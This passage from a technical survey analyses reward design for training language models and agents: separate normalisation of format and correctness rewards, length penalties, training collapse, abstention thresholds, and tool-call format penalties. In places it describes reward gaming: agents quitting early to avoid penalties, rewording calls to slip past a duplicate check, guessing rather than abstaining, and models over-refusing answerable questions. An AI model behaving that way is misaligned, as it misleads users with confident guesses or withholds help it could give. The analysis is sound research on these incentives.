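### GDPO on tool calls

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a task that requires calling software tools. The format reward was 1 if all the required fields appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names and parameters matched the reference. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 100 steps on about 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. The results below are scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five runs.

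| Model and training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures at both sizes, though the larger model's format score improved by only 0.6 points over GRPO. Wang found that removing the division rescued training, but here it left the 1.5B model with 0% format compliance.

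Liu and colleagues say that removing the division can destabilise training. Another possible cause is the difference in reward scales. The format reward has a range of 1 and the correctness reward a range of 6, so format has little influence without the division. In groups where correctness hardly varies, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it increases that influence. If this is right, the division amplified a useful signal here and a harmful one in Wang's runs.

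The model trained without the division also reached 29.26% accuracy but never produced the required format. Learning the format therefore can't explain most of GRPO's gain in accuracy on this benchmark.

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, independently tried the same idea and called it Multi-reward Normalization. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars from images, with one reward for format and one for the correct label. Normalising the two rewards separately raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. They used fixed random seeds, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

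Zhu and colleagues argue that the format reward reaches its maximum early and then dilutes the accuracy reward. But it can do so only while format still varies within a group, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any bonus that every output receives. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer's advantage is 2.31 higher than a wrong answer's. If the right answer and one wrong answer each get a format bonus of 1, the rewards become 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the gap between those two answers shrinks to 1.21.

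Separate normalisation is sensitive to rare events. If 15 of 16 outputs are well formed, the remaining one has a format advantage of −3.87 before weighting. The small constant in the denominator hardly changes this, because the standard deviation is still 0.24. When all 16 are well formed, the format term contributes nothing. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, relies on the constant to handle this case.

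### Lowering the weight of a length reward

Liu and colleagues also tested whether lowering a reward's weight reduces that reward's effect on a model's behaviour. They used a length reward, which, like a format reward, is easy to earn and ignores correctness. An output earned 1 if it had at most 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics, kept the correctness weight at 1, and set the length weight to 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

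On AIME 2024, lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to models learning the easier reward first, even when it has less weight. In a run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first.

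Cancellation within groups may explain part of GRPO's result, but it doesn't explain GDPO's, because GDPO applies the weight after normalising each group. A designer who switches to GDPO therefore still has to test whether changing the weight affects the model's behaviour.

Changing the condition for the reward worked better. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, the results on AIME were:

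| Which short answers earn the length reward | Method | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| All | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| All | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only correct ones | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only correct ones | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The last version was the only one to beat the untrained model's accuracy, and its answers were still much shorter than before training. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain from 53.1% to 57.7% amounts to about 1.4 problems. On four other benchmarks, GDPO's accuracy changed by −0.4 to +1.9 points when the reward became conditional. The weight's effect also became more predictable, and lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-length answers.

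A further experiment, on programming, added a term that is closer to a completion reward. It gave 1 to any program that ran without an error, whether or not the program solved the problem. Adding this term to GDPO reduced the share of programs with errors on all four test sets, for example from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests, but the average share of tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Adding the term to GRPO increased the share of tests passed on three of the four sets. When both methods used all the rewards, their programs passed nearly the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer programs with errors.

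### When every rollout takes the penalty

A large penalty can have no effect when every rollout in a group receives it. If they all score −2, the group provides no more training signal than if they had all scored 0. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) documents a GRPO run that reached this state.

The run trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require information from several documents. The model chose which documents to read and then wrote an answer. It received a reward between 0 and 1 for the answer's word overlap with the reference, and −2 for missing or broken tags or for answering without reading anything.

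| Training step | Format violations | Answer score (violations count as 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.1% | 0.252 |
| 50 | 21.1% | 0.430 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.033 |
| 150 | 100% | 0.000 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.000 |

By step 200 the mean reward was exactly −2 and every group had zero advantage, so the part of the loss that depends on rewards was zero. The outputs were garbled text in several scripts, and the model couldn't recover because it had no better output to compare them with.

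This explains why training couldn't recover, but not why violations rose so sharply after step 50, when most outputs were still valid. Dou acknowledges that the small groups may be partly responsible for the collapse. Each question had only two rollouts, and normalising a pair turns any difference into +1 and −1. Scores of 0.5 and −2 therefore have the same effect as scores of 0.51 and 0.50, so the harsh penalty had no more effect than a small one would have had.

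The entropy term in the training objective may also contribute. It usually pushes the model toward more random output, and can keep doing so after the reward signal disappears. Dou didn't test this explanation, but Verma found no stable setting for a similar bonus when training a search agent.

Dou's own method, CIGPO, also rewards each reading step according to how much the document raises a frozen reference model's probability of giving the correct answer. It normalises this reward separately from the answer score. By step 200, the answer score had risen to 0.518 and violations had fallen to 12.3%. Because Dou ran each method once and introduced several changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separate normalisation.

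### A case where separate normalisation failed

Verma tried normalising reward terms separately in four runs, labelled G1 to G4, each using a different approach. None beat the existing version, which combined the terms into a single reward with the smooth gate mentioned earlier. The runs trained a search agent with five reward terms, for answer accuracy, support from the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and actions. The method is called GDPO, short for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, but it is a different algorithm from NVIDIA's GDPO.

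Verma attributes the problem to correlation between the reward terms. An agent that searches thoroughly tends to answer more accurately but also incurs a larger search penalty, so normalising the terms separately can produce updates that partly cancel. Suppose only one of four rollouts is correct, and only that rollout incurs a small search penalty. Its normalised correctness is +1.73 and its normalised penalty is −1.73, however small the raw penalty. With equal weights, the two cancel completely and the model learns nothing from its only correct answer. GRPO would add the raw rewards before normalising, and the correct answer would still get an advantage of 1.73. Separate normalisation can therefore amplify a minor term, just as GRPO amplifies a format bonus when every answer in the group is wrong.

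The runs are weaker evidence than this calculation. G1 has no recorded score, G2 was unstable, and G4 had learned nothing by about step 250. G3 ran out of memory at about step 213, which is not evidence against the method. The runs also differed in more than their normalisation, and the gated version used a separate technique to stabilise training. Verma accepts that separate normalisation might work where the reward terms are not correlated.

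Format may be a better candidate than search cost because it normally doesn't compete with accuracy, and NVIDIA's tool-calling results fit this view. But format can compete with accuracy under a tight token limit, and the same cancellation could occur there.

### Keeping the bonus at its intended size

The table below compares several remedies on the two groups from the start of the section, with a format bonus of 0.1. The first two columns of numbers show how much advantage a wrong answer gains by being well formed. The last column shows how much advantage a well-formed answer gains by being right, in the group with one right answer. The GDPO figures leave out its batch step.

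| Method | Format gain, all wrong | Format gain, one right | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.00 | 0.22 | 2.16 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GDPO | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.31 |
| GRPO, all-wrong groups dropped | none | 0.22 | 2.16 |
| GRPO, bonus only for right answers | none | none | 2.31 |

Under ordinary GRPO, a well-formed answer to an unsolved problem counts almost as much as a correct answer to a partly solved one. Removing the division by the standard deviation restores the intended ratio of 1 to 10, but it also changes how much the model learns from hard problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with a right-or-wrong reward, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO and to its square without the division. Other things being equal, a problem with a 1% success rate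 produces about 20% as large an update as one with a 50% success rate under GRPO, but only about 4% as large without the division.

Dropping groups with no right answer removes the worst amplification and keeps the bonus in other groups. The filter has to test correctness alone, because total rewards in an all-wrong group can still differ because of format. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) calls the resulting signals "phantom advantages" and cites Wang's work as evidence that this kind of filtering can prevent a collapse. In Wang's own experiments, however, filtering recovered only part of the loss, leaving a shortfall of 9.9 points. Filtering also removes the groups from which the model learns the format at a cold start, so it makes more sense once the model has learned the format. The same is true of a bonus given only for right answers.

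Under ordinary GRPO, lowering *w* won't stop the format bonus from determining the updates on unsolved problems. A team can instead log the share of groups in which every answer is wrong but the format scores differ. While that share is high, the format bonus determines much of what the model learns, even if *w* is only 0.01.

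## Rewarding an answer when the model may not know

The calculations so far treated every finished output as an answer, right or wrong. A model can also abstain (decline to answer), usually by writing "I don't know". A reward that treats abstaining as a failure to finish encourages the model to guess.

### When answering pays

Suppose that a right answer pays 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention *b*, and that any answer, right or wrong, pays an extra *a*. Here λ is the price of an error and *a* is a completion reward for answering. If the model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, answering pays *p* − λ(1 − *p*) + *a* on average. This is more than *b* when:

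*p* > (λ + *b* − *a*) ÷ (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the threshold above which a reward-maximising model answers.

| Price of an error λ | Reward for abstaining *b* | Answer bonus *a* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

With a penalty of λ = 1 for a wrong answer, a bonus of 0.2 for answering lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.4. A bonus of 1 removes any reason to abstain, because a wrong answer then scores 0, the same as "I don't know". With a penalty of 9, a bonus of 1 lowers the threshold only from 0.9 to 0.8.

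The formula depends only on the difference *b* − *a*, so adding 0.2 to the reward for every answer has the same effect as subtracting 0.2 from the reward for every abstention. If every rollout is either an answer or an abstention, GRPO gives identical advantages in both cases, because the rewards differ only by a constant. We can therefore learn about answer bonuses from experiments that varied the reward for abstaining.

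### Right-or-wrong marking already favours guessing

Ordinary marking sets λ, *b* and *a* to 0, which puts the threshold at 0. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

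"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes as trivial its proof that a model scores best by guessing when only correct answers earn credit. Its larger claim is that developers optimise models for benchmarks that mark this way, so the models keep guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric may still rank an abstention below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

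Kalai and colleagues trace the false statements themselves to an earlier stage, when the model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the resulting model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. But they don't consider such errors inevitable, since a model could say "I don't know" instead. They propose that each test question state a confidence target *t*, with a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) for a mistake and 0 for abstaining. Substituting this penalty for λ in the formula gives a threshold of exactly *t*. A target of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

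*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about marking and extends it to reward models trained on human preferences. People often prefer a confident, fluent answer to an uncertain one. The reward model learns this preference, which can have the same effect as an answer bonus even though no designer chose to add one.

### Format checks that reject "I don't know"

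A format check can add an answer bonus by accident. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, abstaining scores 0, and a format reward adds 0.5 for any number in the box. "I don't know" doesn't get the 0.5, so the answer bonus *a* is 0.5 and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

Several rewards described earlier favour guessing over admitting ignorance. In verl's GSM8K example, a wrong guess earns 0.1, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Ghosh and colleagues' reward for responses that contain a number has the same effect.

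The remedy is to give an abstention its own valid format. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) accepts "I don't know" inside the box that would otherwise hold the answer. Its format reward is worth 1, as much as a correct answer, so a check that rejected abstentions would have added a bonus of 1 for answering instead of abstaining. For multiple-choice questions, a designer can add "I don't know" as another option. Hedged wording is harder to classify, because it can pass as either an answer or an abstention.

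### Raising the price of a wrong answer

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied only λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. They call this method Reinforced Hesitation. With no bonus for answering, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above λ ÷ (1 + λ).

One set of runs used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH. The model first learned the answer format in a short round of ordinary training, and then a separate copy was trained for each value of λ. The results below are averaged over 16 outputs for each of 2,538 problems. The same problems were used to choose which checkpoint to report, so the figures may slightly overstate performance.

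| λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The first row supports the argument about right-or-wrong marking, since the model almost never abstained when errors carried no penalty. Raising λ to 1 reduced wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and right ones by only 0.9 points. Raising λ from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 2.5 points, but it also reduced right ones by 19 points.

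Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With λ = 1, the model abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, and its share of wrong answers fell from about 15% to 3% or less.

On these puzzles, a penalty for unfinished outputs further increased the incentive to abstain. An output that broke the format or reached the limit of 4,096 tokens scored −1.5λ, worse than a wrong answer. Before training, the model reached the limit on about 25% of easy puzzles and 90% of hard ones. If λ is 1 and a quarter of attempts reach the limit, an attempt scores 0.75 × (2*p* − 1) − 0.375 on average, where *p* is now the chance that a finished answer is right. The penalty therefore raises the value of *p* above which the average score is positive from 0.5 to 0.75. If 90% of attempts reach the limit,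 the average score is negative even when every finished answer is right.

The model could avoid the penalty by giving up early, and the prompt told it to abstain if it could not reach a clear answer within the limit. In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59% mentioned time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long." So some of the caution the model learned was probably about length rather than knowledge. An agent can have the same incentive to stop a long task early.

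### Changing the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the penalty for an error at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The second column below gives each setting as an answer bonus, with abstention at 0, so a negative bonus penalises answering.

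| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent answer bonus | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

A bonus of 0.5 puts the threshold at 0.25, which is the chance of guessing right among four options. A blind guess then earns the same average reward as abstaining, and neither model abstained.

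Granite's sudden change between the second and third rows also makes sense given its accuracy before training, which was 46.8% without the extra option. A model with that accuracy that couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should answer everything at a threshold of 0.375 and nothing at 0.5, and Granite came close to this. Qwen started at 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and its abstentions increased more gradually. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be off by several points, but the trend is clear in both models.

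The same method had no effect on abstention when Granite trained on Hendrycks Math (also called MATH). Before training, Granite abstained in only 0.03% of its outputs, even though the prompt allowed it. With eight rollouts per problem, at most 0.24% of groups would contain an abstention to reinforce. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the trained model never abstained, answering 66% of problems correctly and 34% incorrectly. Jha and colleagues attribute the lack of abstentions to insufficient exploration. Teaching the model to abstain by imitation before reinforcement learning produced abstentions but lowered accuracy.

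Liang and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining only on answerable questions. About 30% of their training questions were unanswerable, for example because a necessary condition was missing. On these, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention 0, −0.5 or −1, depending on the run. This is equivalent to a bonus of 0, 0.5 or 1 for answering, whether right or wrong, with no penalty for errors.

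Such a reward would never favour abstaining if the model were sure that a question had an answer. Suppose the model thinks the question is unanswerable with probability *q*, and expects the full reward of 1 for abstaining if it is. With a penalty of *c* for a needless abstention and a chance *p* of solving the question if it is answerable, answering has the higher expected reward when (1 − *q*)(*p* + *c*) > *q*. At *q* = 0.5 this means *p* > 1 − *c*. With no penalty, the model should then never answer. With a penalty of 0.5 it should answer if *p* exceeds 0.5, and with a penalty of 1 it should answer if it has any chance of success.

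The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which first learned by imitation to abstain and explain why.

| Penalty for a needless abstention | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

With a penalty of 0.5, the model answered 11 percentage points more of the answerable questions correctly, but it correctly abstained on 18.5 points fewer of the unanswerable ones. Doubling the penalty made little further difference. At all three settings, the model was right on between 72% and 74% of the answerable questions it attempted, so the penalty mainly changed how often it tried. When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of the training data, the model got 67.5% of answerable questions right but abstained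 on only 4.4% of unanswerable ones.

### Fixed and adjustable thresholds

TruthRL (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so its threshold for answering is 0.5 on every question. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise TruthRL for ignoring how hard each question is for the model. They estimate difficulty from *p̂*, the share of right answers in a group of attempts, and propose a reward of 1 − 2*p̂* for abstaining. This reward is 1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds.

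This strengthens the incentive but doesn't move the threshold. An attempt still has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, which equals the reward for abstaining, 1 − 2*p*, only at *p* = 0.5. If the model is right 20% of the time, abstaining beats answering by 0.6 under TruthRL and by 1.2 under the new reward.

Putting this reward directly into GRPO also lowered the advantage of correct answers on hard questions, because a high reward for abstaining raises the group mean. Average accuracy fell by 0.76 points in a test of this version. Pan and colleagues therefore keep the TruthRL rewards unchanged and add 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantages of abstentions after normalisation.

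With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one run of each method, TIAR beat TruthRL on the main measure of abstention in 17 of 31 datasets, and on accuracy in 11 of 24. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would still win at least 17 of 31 comparisons about 36% of the time, so the abstention result is weak evidence of an improvement. Neither method varied an answer bonus.

A threshold of 0.5 is still too low for some uses and too high for others. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a single model could do well at every confidence target if each question stated the target. Tests so far show that this is difficult. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models from 2024 and 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. The models almost never abstained on GSM8K, and never did on 1,273 medical questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, the penalty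 raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 4.9% to 20.8%.

Training helped only a little. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a different λ in each prompt, changing the stated λ moved its abstention rate by 8 points, compared with a range of 34 points across the separately trained models.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, ran a more controlled test in October. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ, and an abstention 0. This is right-or-wrong marking with τ subtracted for every answer, so *a* = −τ and the threshold is τ. Of these studies, this one comes closest to varying an answer bonus directly, but its bonus was always negative. None of the studies gave a positive bonus for every answer.

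Qwen3-14B was trained on 504 trivia questions and tested at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which it had not seen in training. One version of the reward used the threshold stated in the prompt, and another always used 0.75. On TriviaQA, the model trained with the stated threshold answered 27.6% of questions and got 22.1% of those wrong. The model trained with the fixed threshold answered 46.3% and got 31.0% of those wrong. Training with the stated threshold gave a better average score overall, but not on one of the three random seeds, and the 99% interval for the difference included zero. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points with either reward.

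Penalizing wrong answers at all did make a clear difference. In an earlier round with three models and two datasets, Terven and colleagues compared training with this penalty against training with plain right-or-wrong rewards. When the final score also penalized errors, training with the penalty scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question.

Part of the difficulty may come from comparing responses within a group. If all eight responses to a question are answers, each gets the same penalty for answering, so the penalty cancels out, as a bonus for answering would. If a model abstains 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no abstention, so neither a penalty nor a bonus for answering has any effect on them.

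In ordinary GRPO, the size of the bonus cancels in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, much as the format weight does when every answer is wrong. With λ = 1 and *b* = 0, abstentions get the same positive advantage with a bonus of 0.9 as with no bonus. A bonus of 1.1 gives wrong answers the higher reward, so the advantage of abstentions becomes negative.

Terven and colleagues got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a second model, the selector, to predict whether each answer was right. The system showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. On TriviaQA, the selector let through answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's confidence let through 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On the NQ-Open dataset, the selector still scored slightly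 worse than always abstaining.

### Models that abstain too often

A model can also learn to refuse everything. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this on the logic puzzles with λ = 20, which sets the threshold at 0.95. On MedMCQA, the model trained with λ = 10 abstained on 99.6% of questions. They point out that its threshold of 0.91 was higher than the accuracy of any of their medical models, the best of which reached 87% on the questions it chose to answer. A threshold is useful only if the model can identify questions that it answers with at least that accuracy.

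High abstention early in training can be temporary. With λ = 10, the abstention rate on easy logic puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and then fell to 10% by step 300, so stopping the run at the peak would have made the high rate look permanent.

Mohamadi and colleagues also gave the model trained with λ = 0 the problems that the more cautious models skipped. On MATH, it solved only 34% of the 154 problems on which the λ = 1 model usually abstained, but 75% of the 878 on which the λ = 10 model did. Abstaining on those 878 was still better on average under the λ = 10 scoring, because answering would score about 0.75 − 10 × 0.25 = −1.75. Some abstentions on the logic puzzles look like mistakes even under that scoring. The λ = 10 model abstained between 69% and 78% of the time on three puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved in at least 98% of attempts.

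The mix of training questions can matter as much as the reward. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on questions about dated events, some of which had no answer. The model rarely abstained when 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable, but it always abstained when the share was 50%.

The reward helps explain both results. A correct abstention earned 1, an exact right answer earned 2, and other outputs earned 0, apart from partial credit for answers that shared words with the reference. Ignoring that partial credit, always abstaining earns 0.5 per question in the balanced dataset, while always answering earns 0.5 × 2 × *p* = *p*, where *p* is the share of answerable questions the model gets right. Always answering therefore earns more only if the model gets more than half of the answerable questions right. In the original dataset, it earns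 more once the model gets about 7% of them right.

Abstention learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another. On SQuAD v2, a reading test, the untrained model abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions. After reinforcement learning on the easier set of dated questions, it abstained on 11 of them. Abstention transferred better in Abstain-R1, where correct abstentions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one unfamiliar test and from 82.3% to 91.4% on another. A designer should measure abstention on the kinds of questions that users will ask, as well as on held-out training questions.

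### Paying for answers when abstaining is costly

An answer bonus makes sense when leaving a question unanswered harms the user. Suppose a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and an abstention does 0.4 times as much harm because the user has to wait for a person to help. Setting *b* to −0.4, or *a* to 0.4, lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. If a wrong answer could do 20 times as much harm, as with advice on a drug dose, the same setting lowers the threshold only from 0.95 to 0.93.

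Abstaining does less harm when another system can take over, so there is less reason to reward the first model for answering. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each MATH problem to their λ = 10 model first, then to models trained with lower penalties whenever the previous one abstained. Stopping after the λ = 1 model got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, using an average of 1.53 queries per problem. The λ = 0 model alone also got 88.5% right, but 11.4% wrong.

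The Abstain-R1 results suggest that whether to penalise needless abstention depends on how many of users' questions are unanswerable. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 increased right answers by 11.0 points and wrong answers by 2.4 points on answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, it increased answers where the model should have abstained by 18.5 points. If a right answer is worth +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, the penalty is worthwhile when fewer than about 32% of users' questions are unanswerable. If an error is worth −3, that limit falls to about 6%.

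## Rewarding valid steps and finished runs in tool-using agents

An agent that books flights or searches a database may call tools many times before it answers. Each call has to be well formed, and after each result the agent can continue or stop. Rewards for format and completion can therefore affect many decisions within one rollout.

Small error rates add up over a long run. If 2% of an agent's calls are malformed and a single malformed call ends the run, about 82% of 10-call runs and 67% of 20-call runs reach the end. At 5%, those shares fall to 60% and 36%.

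The designer also has to decide when to give the reward. With a single reward at the end, if a run fails because of its ninth call, training also makes the eight good calls before it less likely. A reward at each step can single out the bad call, but it may let the agent collect rewards without finishing the task.

Stopping is also an action, so training can make it more or less likely. An agent that stops receives none of the penalties or rewards that later steps would have brought.

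### Ending the run at a malformed call

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty at each step. Their system, Agent World Model, generates simulated applications, such as shops and travel services, each with its own database and tools. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 526 of these applications, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per task.

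The software checks the format at every step. The agent must write some reasoning in every message, ask for the list of tools exactly once and before any other call, use only tools on that list, and supply valid arguments. A violation ends the run immediately and earns −1. If the run ends normally, a language model judges the result with the help of code that compares the database before and after the run. Every step then earns 1 if the task was completed, 0.1 if it was partly completed, or 0 if it failed.

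With this penalty, format errors quickly fell to a low level and the average rollout took about 27% less time. In training without it, the error rate was still above 20% after 50 steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. Some of the time saved may come from ending bad runs early, which doesn't require a penalty.

Harsh format penalties hurt training in two experiments described earlier. Zeng and colleagues' models got worse with a penalty of −1, and Dou's search agent collapsed until every rollout received the penalty. The Qwen3 models may have done better because they could already call tools, and because a group of 16 runs is more likely to contain some valid ones.

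It isn't clear whether the penalty discourages only the bad call. The reward rule gives 0 to the valid steps before it, but the published training objective uses one advantage for the whole run, which would make those steps less likely too.

The penalty can also make quitting more rewarding than continuing. Suppose a task needs 10 more calls and each has a 5% chance of being malformed. The agent gets through all 10 about 60% of the time, and then completes the task with probability *p*. The expected reward is about 0.60*p* − 0.40 for continuing and 0 for stopping with the task undone, so continuing is better only if *p* is above 0.67. If the error rate falls to 1%, the threshold drops to 0.11. If it stays at 5% but the penalty is 0.2 instead of 1, the threshold is 0.13. This arithmetic suggests that a smaller penalty is safer while the agent still makes many errors, but the experiment didn't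 compare penalty sizes.

Another format rule discourages refusals by requiring any run with more than one turn to include at least one successful call besides the request for the tool list. An agent that reads the list, finds no suitable tool and says so gets −1, while one that makes a valid but useless call gets 0. In terms of the abstention thresholds in the previous section, trying always gets a higher reward than declining.

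On a function-calling benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 53.8 to 65.9, but its score on the hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think the format reward probably caused this drop, because it encourages tool use and penalises refusals. The hallucination score changed by less than half a point for the other two models, so the evidence for this side effect is weak.

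### Rejecting repeated tool calls

A format check can also test for calls that are valid but useless. In *VideoBrain*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model starts with 16 frames and can request more over up to five rounds. One tool finds frames that match a description, and another takes evenly spaced frames from part of the video.

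A run that fails the format check earns 0, even if its answer is right. A run that passes earns 0.05 for format, up to 1 for accuracy and up to 0.5 for suitable tool use. To pass, a run needs matching tags with some content inside them, valid tool calls and no duplicate calls. A call counts as a duplicate if it repeats an earlier description exactly or requests the same range of frames to within one frame. An agent could get past this rule by rewording the description or moving the range by two frames.

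When Zou and colleagues removed the check, they saw the model make many duplicate or redundant calls, though they give no count. Accuracy on LVBench, a test with videos of 30 to 140 minutes, fell from 41.3% to 39.7%, and the average number of frames rose from 21.6 to 23.3. The tools return four or eight frames per call, so the increase is less than half a call per question, unless the count leaves out repeated frames. They also removed all the format rules together, so the results don't show how much the duplicate rule contributed.

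The reward for tool use may add to the problem. Before training, the researchers sorted the questions by whether they seemed to need extra frames. On those that did, a tool call earns 0.5 with a right answer and 0.2 with a wrong one, so a wrong answer scores 0.25 in total after a tool call and 0.05 without one. The 0.2 is meant to stop the model from avoiding tools on hard questions, a failure that the researchers anticipate but don't report. If every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's normalisation makes the whole update depend on this small difference.

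To discourage unnecessary tool calls, the reward adds 0.5 for a right answer without tools on questions where the first 16 frames are enough, and nothing if the model used tools. Removing all the tool-use rewards lowered accuracy to 39.0%.

The trained model still stopped too early on some questions. Zou and colleagues examined 70 wrong answers given after tool calls and attributed 17% of them to incomplete exploration. A format check can't detect this, because a run that stops too early can still be correctly formatted.

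### Penalties for runs that never finish

Truncation penalties were common in mathematical reasoning before designers applied them to agents. DAPO, an open training recipe from 2025, used a gradual one. The penalty was zero for outputs of up to 16,384 tokens, then rose steadily to 1 at the limit of 20,480, so an output of 18,432 tokens lost 0.5. The DAPO team worried that a sudden penalty would punish sound reasoning merely for being long.

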